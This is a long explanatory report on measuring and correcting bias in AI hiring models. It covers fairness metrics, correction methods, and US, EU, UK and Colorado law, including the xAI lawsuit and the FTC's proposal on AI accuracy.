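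None of these studies followed a language model from its benchmark score to an employer's actual decisions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are uncertain how well their scores predict behaviour in uses such as writing recommendation letters. The best evidence from real hiring concerns a different kind of algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all of whom used assessments from one vendor. General (2026) identifies the vendor as pymetrics in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*.

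Earlier research had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US employment law does. They found that about 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group. According to General, about 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced if the algorithm had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position.

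The pooled data came from real applicants, so they were much closer to actual use than any benchmark, but the problem still did not show up in them. The résumé experiment found the same pattern in language models, with an average gap near zero but gaps in particular occupations. A low overall bias score for a model is therefore weak evidence about any one job. A high score is more informative because it shows that the model can treat groups differently under at least some conditions, which gives an employer reason to check whether this happens in its own use.

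### The case for testing the model anyway

Tests of the model itself are cheap. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions for about $150 in access fees and 400 hours on a graphics processor. A proper study of one hiring system might need thousands of applicants and years of performance records. Many small employers will never run one, so for their applicants the developer's test may be the only one anybody does.

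Such tests can also catch gross failures before release. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini added racial and gender diversity to images of historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been men of European descent. Testers would have found this with a few dozen prompts, without choosing between equalised odds and predictive parity. Likewise, if a model recommended lower pay whenever an applicant had a Black-associated name, that would be unfair on any plausible account of fairness, and testers could detect it by changing only the name.

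Developers can also examine a model's neurons and prune the model, which customers can't do without its internal numbers. Zhang and colleagues examined the neurons of seven models but had to leave out GPT-5.6-Luna because OpenAI does not publish that model's internal numbers. An employer who buys access to GPT-5.6-Luna can change the model's instructions, remove names or stop using it, but can't prune it.

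The strongest argument for having developers test their models is that many organisations use the same few. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants who faced one vendor's algorithms at several employers were rejected by all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Someone whom a popular language model misjudges could similarly lose one opportunity after another, even if each employer sees only a single unremarkable rejection. A developer that finds and fixes the cause helps that person at every organisation that uses the model.

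A bad fix would affect just as many users. If a developer trained a model to ignore group membership to improve its BBQ score, every employer who asked it about religious accommodation might get worse advice. Developers therefore have good reason to test for difference awareness alongside BBQ and to publish results by occupation and group instead of one average.

The employer in the running example would still have to run its own test. It could put its 2,000 applications through the language model, with the exact instructions it plans to use, and count whom the model selects. Those counts would provide the missing inputs for the fairness metrics. The employer would have to repeat the test for each type of job, and again whenever the developer released a new version or the employer rewrote its instructions.

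## Correcting a model when laws pull in different directions

Suppose the employer has tested its model and wants to narrow the gap between its selection rates, 50 per cent for A and 38 per cent for B, before it rejects anyone. It could change the training data, the training objective, the cut-off or, if it uses a language model, the instructions. A court might allow one of these corrections and forbid another that produces almost the same selection rates.

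### Where to intervene

The earliest place to intervene is the data. Reweighing, a method developed by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, makes some training records count for more than others, so that the favourable label becomes equally common in every group. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose the training data have the same proportions as the 2,000 applicants. Good performers make up 40 per cent of the total, so if performance were unrelated to group, B would have 400 of them instead of 300. Each good performer in B therefore gets a weight of 400/300, or 1.33, and everyone else in B gets 600/700, or 0.86. In A, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 40 per cent, so a model trained on these data is less likely to give people in B lower scores.

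Reweighing lowers A's base rate from 50 to 40 per cent even if A's records are right. It doesn't correct wrong records, whereas a review by new assessors might.

The developer can also leave the data alone and change the training objective. Training normally adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. The developer can add a penalty for the gap between groups:

training loss = prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

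If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the gap narrows and the model becomes less accurate. Someone has to choose λ, and no statistical rule determines the right value.

A model that can't use group membership directly can narrow a gap between groups only through features that differ between them. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) simulated hiring data in which women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to reduce the gap between the sexes favoured long hair, although hair had nothing to do with the job. This helped some long-haired men and harmed some short-haired women.

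After a model is trained, the employer can keep its scores and set a different cut-off for each group. This doesn't require retraining the model or having access to its internals, so the employer can do it with a vendor's product.

An employer that uses a language model could tell it to disregard career breaks, ignore applicants' sex, or favour B in close cases. Such instructions are easy to write, but their effects are hard to predict. In the experiments on difference awareness, telling a model to avoid bias often made it worse at recognising differences that mattered.

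These methods require different information about people's protected characteristics:

| Correction | Needs people's groups during development | Needs each new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing the data | Yes | No |
| Penalising the gap in training | Yes | No |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction to ignore a feature | No | No |
| Instruction to favour a group | No | Yes, unless the model guesses |
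| Dropping a criterion for everyone | Only to find out which criterion widens the gap | No |

Whichever correction the employer chooses, it will need to know which group people belong to in order to check whether the correction worked.

### Twenty more people from group B

The employer could pass the four-fifths rule by selecting 20 more people from B. In the calibrated scores shown earlier, 220 people in B fell below the cut-off with a score of 0.2. The employer could lower the cut-off for B alone and pick 20 of these people at random, and about four of them would perform well. But 500 people in A also scored 0.2 and were just as likely to perform well, and the employer would reject all of them because they belong to A.

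The employer could look for a weak criterion instead. Suppose the model gives extra points for an unbroken employment history, and dropping this criterion produces the second version.

| | Original model | Lower cut-off for B | Criterion dropped for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 500 | 500 | 480 |
| Selected from B | 380 | 400 | 400 |
| Selection ratio | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Good performers among those selected | 640 of 880 | 644 of 900 | 634 of 880 |
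| Decisions that match the records | 80.0% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Both corrections pass the four-fifths rule and match the performance records equally often, but they give rejected applicants from A different grounds for complaint. With separate cut-offs, someone in A could truthfully say that they had no chance of success with an application that could have succeeded had they been in B. If the employer drops the criterion instead, some people in A lose places they would otherwise have had, but identical applications from A and B get the same result.

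### What US law allows

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported scores on a general aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different scores. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might have to decide whether a model's score counts as a test score, but the general ban on disparate treatment would probably rule out separate cut-offs anyway.

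US law has sometimes let employers take group membership into account in other ways. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who scored 75 in an interview to her 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to consider sex as one factor under a plan to correct such imbalances. But the agency compared individual candidates and did not change anyone's score. An employer who relied on the case today would take a considerable risk, because the EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on affirmative action.

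The result also depends on which characteristic separates the groups. If B were workers over 40 and A were younger workers, the federal age discrimination statute would not prohibit a lower cut-off for B. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the statute lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores does not mention age.

Dropping a weak criterion is much safer, especially if the employer does it early. In *Ricci*, the Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out exam results, but said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer who removes the points for unbroken employment before inviting applications is designing a test, while one who scores 2,000 people, looks at the results by race and then switches models is closer to New Haven's position.

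Some critics would object even to the early change if the employer made it to alter the racial balance. The parents in the Montgomery County schools case make this kind of objection. A defender can reply that nobody is entitled to have a criterion kept when it barely predicts performance, and that the employer would have a good reason to drop it even if doing so had no racial effect. This reply is more convincing when the criterion predicts poorly, as in the example.

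Reweighing and penalised training are harder to classify because the finished model treats identical applications the same way, but group membership has influenced the weight it gives each feature. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews avoided this uncertainty by using demographic data only to compare finished models.

### Positive action in Europe

European law calls such preferences positive action. The EU directives allow member states to adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. A private employer therefore needs a basis in national law, which German law provides. The Court of Justice has set limits in a series of cases, mostly about women in public employment:

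- In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. The Court held that this went too far.
- In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a similar preference because it allowed a man to succeed if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a Swedish rule allowed a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court rejected it.
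- In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented.

Under these cases, it matters how many places the employer has. If it can add 20 places, it is choosing among people who all scored 0.2. An automatic preference for B would resemble *Kalanke*, while a preference that could be overridden after assessing each applicant individually might satisfy *Marschall*. But if the employer can select only 880 people, it would have to take 392 from B and 488 from A to reach the four-fifths ratio. Twelve people in A who scored 0.8 would lose their places to people in B who scored 0.2, which looks like *Abrahamsson*. The employer would have a better argument under *Badeck* if selection led only to an interview. It is less clear how far these cases extend to ethnicity.

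Britain's Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group who is "as qualified as" another, but not as a routine policy. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated all 127 candidates who passed its interviews as equally qualified and then favoured those from under-represented groups. An employer would probably make the same mistake if it treated everyone above a model's cut-off as equally qualified.

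In the EU and Britain, an employer doesn't need a positive-action exception to drop a weak criterion. If the criterion puts B at a disadvantage and isn't necessary, the ban on indirect discrimination may require the employer to drop it. South Africa's Employment Equity Act goes further by requiring larger employers to take affirmative action, including preferential treatment and numerical goals but not quotas. A company with offices in Chicago and Johannesburg therefore can't assume that the same correction is lawful in both places.

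### Using sensitive data to find bias

An employer can't correct a gap between ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer in Berlin can test for a gap between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

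The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an exception, Article 4a, to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. It replaced Article 10(5), an earlier exception that only providers of high-risk systems could use. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) linked the earlier exception to providers' duty to examine their datasets for bias. Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The AI Act classifies systems for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the exception now covers both the vendor of such a system and the employer that uses it.

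They may process such data only exceptionally, and only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, can use the exception only for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. All of them must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
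2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect security and privacy.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls, documentation and confidentiality duties.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
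6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The extension to deployers matters because the vendor may never see the applicants. One reason the preamble gives for it is that bias can result from what deployers do. The preamble also mentions eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias can prevent whole groups from accessing services.

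The fourth condition makes it difficult for the employer and the vendor to cooperate. The employer has the applications, and the vendor can change the model, but the employer can't send the vendor a file of applicants' ethnicities. The employer could run the test itself and report only the overall rates, provided they didn't identify anyone. An employer that deletes the data after correcting the model, as the fifth condition requires, may find it harder to prove in a later lawsuit what it tested, and it would have to collect new data to check next year's applicants.

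Article 4a could help the employer compare the two versions of the model, because the employer would need applicants' ethnicity only for that test. Separate cut-offs would require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the employer used them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirements of strict necessity and prompt deletion. Even if data protection law allowed this use, the limits on positive action would still apply.

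Even with the exception, the employer still has to ask applicants for the data, and they may refuse. Article 4a also doesn't require deployers or providers of other systems to look for bias. Its conditions could therefore discourage a cautious employer from investigating, even though the employer might later need the results to defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination.

### Colorado's duty and the lawsuit against it

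Colorado tried to make developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems responsible for preventing discrimination through Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differential treatment and impact. It did not prescribe a metric or a correction. Its definition of discrimination excluded the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

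Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after a delay. On 9 April, xAI, which develops the language model Grok, asked a federal court to block it, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to conform to the state's views. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that xAI called key provisions unconstitutionally vague and alleged that the law burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection.

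The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. The National Law Review reported that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. The Department's complaint relied on equal protection. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the Department claimed that the law both compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex, religion and other characteristics.

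The claim that the law compelled discrimination applies the general argument against disparate impact to AI developers, who might adjust results by group to avoid liability. The exemption for diversity programmes supports the claim that the law authorised discrimination, because the exemption protected some efforts to help particular groups. Colorado could have answered that reasonable care doesn't require separate cut-offs for each group. An employer could test its model, drop criteria that do little to predict performance, and record its reasons. If so, the law would have encouraged discrimination only where employers chose the crudest way to comply, which is to adjust results by group.

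On 27 April the court paused the case and suspended enforcement at the request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, without deciding who was right. Accounts differ on what restarts the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI had 28 days to file a new motion after the state either issued final rules or passed replacement legislation. The legal news site LawFuel put the deadline at 28 days after the state finished its rules, even with a replacement law in place.

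Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the bill repealed and re-enacted the earlier provisions with new requirements. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must notify people and give them further information after an adverse outcome. These duties mostly concern what organisations disclose about a decision, so they give an employer less reason to adjust results by group. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, noted that the replacement removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

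The attorney general published draft rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. For that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to comply. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw considered that promise too vague for businesses to rely on.

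*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suit was still pending in October and enforcement was suspended. According to LawFuel, the suspension also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date the new duties begin. Employers may therefore have to comply with a law that the state can't yet enforce.

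### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

A developer that corrects a model might also have to answer to the FTC. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat some undisclosed changes to AI outputs as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency proposed the statement on 1 July, as the December executive order had directed, and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. It is separate from the statement on disparate impact that the FTC adopted in August.

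The law firm Steptoe sets out the argument that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, state or imply that the outputs are the best they can reasonably achieve. Consumers therefore expect accuracy and seldom check the outputs. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards a different goal without telling consumers is likely to mislead them, whether its motive is its own politics, public pressure or a state law. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, including "hallucinations". A company can avoid the problem with a clear and conspicuous disclosure that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for, but boilerplate is unlikely to be enough.

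In its announcement, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's law, which it said "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. It argued that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Colorado replaced its 2024 act, but according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC thinks the new act still exposes AI companies to liability for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product.

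The hiring example shows why the FTC might be right. Suppose the vendor secretly lowers the cut-off for B and tells employers only that its product finds the people most likely to perform well. An employer would interview 20 people it had no reason to prefer over 500 others with the same score, and might face a disparate treatment suit over a rule it didn't know about. That employer could reasonably complain of deception. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and cited earlier FTC cases against false claims about how well such products work.

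But disclosure might not help the vendor much. A prominent notice that the system lowers the cut-off for one racial group would be close to an admission of disparate treatment. A vendor that had dropped a weak criterion for everyone could disclose that change more safely, though it might be unsure whether it had to disclose it, since the change also lowered measured accuracy by 0.6 points.

Civil-rights groups reject the idea that anti-discrimination laws make AI systems less truthful. The ACLU (2026) argues that choosing whom to hire is conduct, which governments may regulate even when a model makes the choice. It also argues that reasonable consumers expect products to comply with the law, and that the FTC offers no evidence to the contrary. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the technical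 premise, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, object that developers shape outputs at every stage and that nobody considers all such shaping deceptive. For example, companies stop their models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, even when the training data would allow it. The attorneys general add that a policy statement can't declare a state law preempted, because only Congress or the courts can do that.

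Digital-rights groups are more concerned about government control of speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer if an agency thought they had put ideology before accuracy. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

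This objection resembles xAI's argument against Colorado. If developing a model is always protected expression, it is hard for a state to require corrections or for a federal agency to penalise them. The ACLU avoids this result by distinguishing what a chatbot writes from decisions about jobs, housing or credit. On that view, the First Amendment would give a hiring model little protection from state or federal regulation, and the dispute would be about what counts as an accurate hiring decision.

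### Accurate about what?

Public Knowledge and its co-authors think accuracy is easy to define for a medical classifier with reliable labels and harder to define for a model that evaluates job applications. They think the concept is incoherent when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole, because the model can get an individual fact wrong but there is no single correct way to answer most requests. They also argue that developers have no unaltered version to return to. After its initial training, a model has learned statistical patterns in text, and developers have to make choices about its behaviour before it becomes useful.

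The hiring model does have labels, but they may be wrong. Suppose, as before, that managers failed to record 100 of B's 400 good performers, and that the original model selects 20 of those 100. New assessors discover the mistake, and the vendor retrains the model on corrected records. The new model selects 80 per cent of B's 400 good performers and 20 per cent of the others, the same rates as in A. It therefore selects 440 people from B, instead of 380.

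| | Decisions that match the old records | Decisions that match actual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 77% |
| Retrained model | 77% | 80% |

Someone with only the old records would conclude that the vendor had given up three percentage points of accuracy to select more people from B, but measured by how people really performed, accuracy had risen by the same amount. The ACLU and the attorneys general are right that removing bias can make a model more accurate in cases like this one.

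But if the old records were correct, the same change would make the model worse at predicting performance, and a vendor that concealed this would mislead its customers. According to Steptoe, the FTC's example of deception is a developer that distorts answers to correct what it "believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". The vendor therefore needs evidence about the records, such as the new assessors' reviews. A general belief that managers are often biased would not show which 100 people they had misjudged, or whether they had misjudged anyone.

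The choice of label raises the same problem even when every record is correct. The hospital tool predicted medical costs accurately, but Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score. Changing its target from cost to illness would make it predict spending less accurately. Whether that would frustrate a hospital's reasonable expectations depends on whether it bought the tool to identify patients with high costs or patients who are sick.

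Separate cut-offs leave the predictions unchanged. If the model gives someone a 20 per cent chance of performing well, that estimate can be right whether or not the employer interviews them. Choosing that person over someone in group A with the same score may be discrimination, but it doesn't make the score less accurate. A vendor misleads the employer if it applies different cut-offs but presents the final list as a ranking by predicted performance.

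The right test of the model's accuracy therefore depends on what the vendor says it predicts. Agreement with managers' ratings is a fair test if the vendor says the model predicts those ratings, but the ratings may not measure job performance. A vendor that says its model predicts job performance, and doesn't disclose that it knows the ratings are biased, may mislead its customers by leaving the model uncorrected.

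## Writing the claim and deciding who answers for it

Nobody can test the claim "our hiring model is unbiased", because it doesn't specify a decision, a population or a measure. The employer in the running example could replace it with one that an outsider could check. Suppose that all 2,000 people applied for the same customer-service job in Chicago between January and June 2026, and that group A is the white applicants and group B is the Black applicants.

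### The hiring claim, rewritten

| Detail | What the employer would write |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to invite an applicant to an interview. We invite everyone who scores at least 0.5, and recruiters cannot overrule the score. |
| People and date | 2,000 people who described themselves as white or Black and applied for this job between January and June 2026. Version 1 of the model scored them. |
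| Comparison | All white applicants with all Black applicants. We did not adjust for qualifications or anything else. |
| Main measure, chosen before the test | We invited 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. The gap is 12 points (range 8 to 16) and the ratio is 0.76 (range 0.69 to 0.84). |
| Other measures | We invited 80% of the recorded good performers in each group. Among the people we invited, 80% of white applicants and 63% of Black applicants were good performers. |
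| Quality of the records | "Good performer" means a good rating from a manager, and nobody has reviewed the ratings. If managers overlooked 100 good performers among the Black applicants, we invited between 60% and 85% of the good performers in that group. |
| Justification | 73% of the people we invited were good performers, compared with 14% of those we rejected. We turned down a version with a ratio of 0.83 because it finds six fewer good performers. |
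| Law considered | Title VII only. We have not considered Illinois law or the law of any other country. |
| Not tested | Sex, age, disability, combinations of characteristics, other jobs and cities, later versions of the model, and whether any input is a proxy for race. |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which allow for chance in who applied. The range for the ratio includes 0.80, so the employer can't be sure that the model would fail the four-fifths rule on a larger group of similar applicants. The rates of 80 per cent are equal in this sample, but the underlying rates could differ by about 6 points in either direction.

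A real employer has records only for the people it hired, so it couldn't calculate what share of all the good performers the model identifies. It should explain in the statement why this figure is missing.

The row on law also shows that the employer considered only federal law, so a reader will know to ask about state law. That omission matters because Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the use of AI in employment when it results in illegal discrimination.

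The words "unbiased" and "lawful" don't appear in the table. The employer gives its reasons for the gap, but a judge might reject them. The table's nine rows are too many for a sales brochure, but a shorter version can still be accurate: "In a test on 2,000 white and Black applicants for one job in Chicago in early 2026, the model invited 50 per cent of white and 38 per cent of Black applicants. Full results are available."

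The developer of a general-purpose model can't fill in most of these rows. It could report a test like this one, in which the figures are invented:

> In October 2026 we gave version 3 of our model 25,000 pairs of invented applications for 50 jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. Most Americans would associate one name with a white person and the other with a Black person. On average, the rates at which the model recommended an interview for the two groups differed by less than half a percentage point. For one job they differed by 6 points. We used our own instructions, in English. We have not tested real applicants or any customer's instructions, and we do not claim that any use of the model is lawful.

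The last sentence is necessary because whether a gap is lawful depends on the employer's reasons and the alternatives it rejected. The developer could test one customer's instructions on that customer's applicants, but any claim based on the result would be about the customer's hiring system.

### How such claims go wrong

An employer that chooses its metric after seeing the results can make almost any model look good. The employer in the example could report only that its model finds 80 per cent of the good performers in each group, which is true but leaves out the 12-point gap. A single metric published without the underlying counts is a warning sign. Anyone who has the four counts for each group can calculate the other metrics. A dated test plan is better still, because it shows that the employer chose its metric in advance.

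A developer may also cite a benchmark that has little to do with how customers use the model. A near-perfect score on BBQ, for example, doesn't show whom an employer using the model would interview. Readers can spot this problem when a claim cites a benchmark without saying which decisions the model will be used for.

A third problem is that the applicants change. Suppose only 20 per cent of next year's applicants from B are good performers, down from 30, and the model's error rates stay the same. The model would select 32 per cent of them, and the ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.64. The employer's statement would still be true of early 2026, but repeating it in 2027 would mislead people. To notice that the statement is out of date, a reader needs the date of the test and a description of the people in it.

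Vendors can also present compliance in one country as compliance everywhere. The second version of the hiring model passes the four-fifths rule, so a vendor might advertise it as "compliant" to an employer in Berlin, where no such threshold exists and the employer has to prove that its method is necessary. Buyers should be suspicious when a vendor says "compliant" without naming a statute.

Finally, readers can mistake a claim about a model's inputs for a claim about its results. HR Dive (2026) quotes a statement by Workday, which sells recruiting software, that its AI tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Applicants who are suing the company allege that its tools used employment gaps and medical leave, which are more common among people with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Both the statement and the allegation could be true, because a model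 that has never received anyone's disability status can still put disabled people at a disadvantage.

### What the developer and the deployer each know

The vendor of the hiring model knows which records it used for training and what outcome the model predicts. It may also know whether other customers have found the same gap. The employer knows who applied, what the job involves, what happened to the people it rejected and how recruiters used the scores.

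The employer also sets the cut-off, which can matter more than anything the vendor did. In the calibrated scores shown earlier, everyone selected from A scored 0.8, but 320 of the 380 people selected from B scored 0.6. If the employer raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, it would still select 50 per cent of A but only 6 per cent of B. The vendor's model would be the same, and the vendor might never find out unless the employer reported its results.

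### Disclosure and evaluation in place of fixed results

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose duties that roughly follow this division of knowledge. They argue that nobody can prescribe a fair result, such as a selection ratio of at least 0.80, for a model whose uses are unknown, but a regulator can still prescribe what developers and deployers must find out and disclose.

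Developers would have two main duties. They would study how their training choices affect fairness in later uses, or disclose enough for outside researchers to do so. They would also disclose which organisations use their models and for what. Without this information, a developer and a deployer can each blame the other when something goes wrong, and nobody can see when the same model rejects the same people in several places.

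Raman and colleagues don't want to require developers to remove all bias from a model before release. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. Raman and colleagues also don't ask developers to disclose their pretraining data, partly because companies often treat it as confidential and partly because researchers don't yet know how to interpret it.

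Deployers would disclose how they use the model, how it adapts its answers to individual users, and which social groups those users belong to. Some of this information would go only to auditors or public agencies. Deployers would also have to run several kinds of test, which Raman and colleagues classify by whether they take place before or after deployment, whether the data are real or artificial, and whether an insider or an outsider runs them. A developer's benchmark is usually an internal test run on artificial data before release. The employer's test on 2,000 past applicants is also internal and can take place before deployment, but it uses real data.

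Each kind of test can miss problems that another would catch. For example, researchers found that a stereotype test had confused nationality with race by swapping one group for another in a sentence about Norwegian salmon. Reports from the public concern real cases, but people can only report harms they have noticed.

The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't specify when a deployer has to change anything. The employer could publish the whole table and keep selecting 50 per cent of A and 38 per cent of B. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability and that sector-specific laws might set thresholds. Their proposal would therefore have to work alongside employment law, which gives the rejected applicant someone to sue. The four-fifths rule is crude, but it at least gives an employer a threshold for starting an investigation.

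Disclosure also has drawbacks. Records of who belongs to which group could endanger non-citizens or gay people if a government misused them. Paperwork is also easier for a large company than for a small one, so Raman and colleagues want the duties to depend on the organisation's size and the severity of the possible harm. They would apply the rules to whole systems, because human oversight often fails to prevent bias. They contrast this with a New York City law on hiring tools that exempted those with human oversight.

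### Duties and a draft standard in the EU

The EU's AI Act already divides duties between providers, who are usually the developers, and deployers. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring models, must look for and reduce discriminatory bias during development and monitor the system once it is on the market. Deployers' duties include following the provider's instructions.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also added Article 4a, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

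Some hiring models may be exempt from the duties for longer. According to the preamble, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before a cut-off date can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it could discourage a vendor from redesigning a model to narrow a gap between groups, since the redesign might make all the duties apply.

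Providers need to know what counts as adequate work on bias, and a European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to define this but is still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains that the European Commission requested the standard to support the Act's rules on data. Standards bodies circulated a working draft in March 2026, and the German body's listing, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the current draft to November 2026.

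According to its abstract, the draft covers bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications for the system. This wording could let companies avoid a finding of bias by choosing what to specify. If the vendor and the employer specify equalised odds, without any input from the applicants, the hiring model has no unwanted bias, even though it selects 50 per cent of A and only 38 per cent of B.

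The wording is defensible. The people who write a standard can't know every use of every system, and a written specification gives an auditor something to check. According to the abstract, the standard "includes" this kind of bias, so it may also cover others. A company's specification also can't change the law. Following a standard can help a provider show that it meets the AI Act, but a court in Berlin would still apply the ban on indirect discrimination.

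### Colorado: each pays for its own fault

Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, divides liability for discrimination between an AI system's developer and its deployer, such as an employer, according to their relative fault. Goodwin explains that people can't sue under the act itself; the division applies when someone wins a claim under an existing anti-discrimination law. The developer is liable if the employer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. The employer is responsible for its own decisions and for any use the developer didn't intend.

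Suppose an applicant in Denver wins $100,000, and a court finds the vendor 60 per cent at fault because its model gave points for an unbroken employment history. The vendor owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant can't collect the vendor's $60,000 from the employer, because the law rules out joint and several liability, under which each would owe the full amount.

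The law also voids indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's liability. Without this rule, a large vendor could make every small employer promise to pay for the vendor's mistakes. Goodwin expects both sides to test their systems more carefully as a result, even though the new law dropped the old one's requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes.

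Vendors also have a reason to define the intended use narrowly. If the vendor's documents recommend a cut-off of 0.5 and the employer uses 0.7, the vendor will argue that the employer caused the 44-point gap. The law exempts consumer chatbots whose terms forbid using their output in decisions such as hiring. An employer who pasted applications into such a chatbot anyway would probably be solely responsible for the result.

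Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit has suspended its enforcement. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before seeking penalties, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

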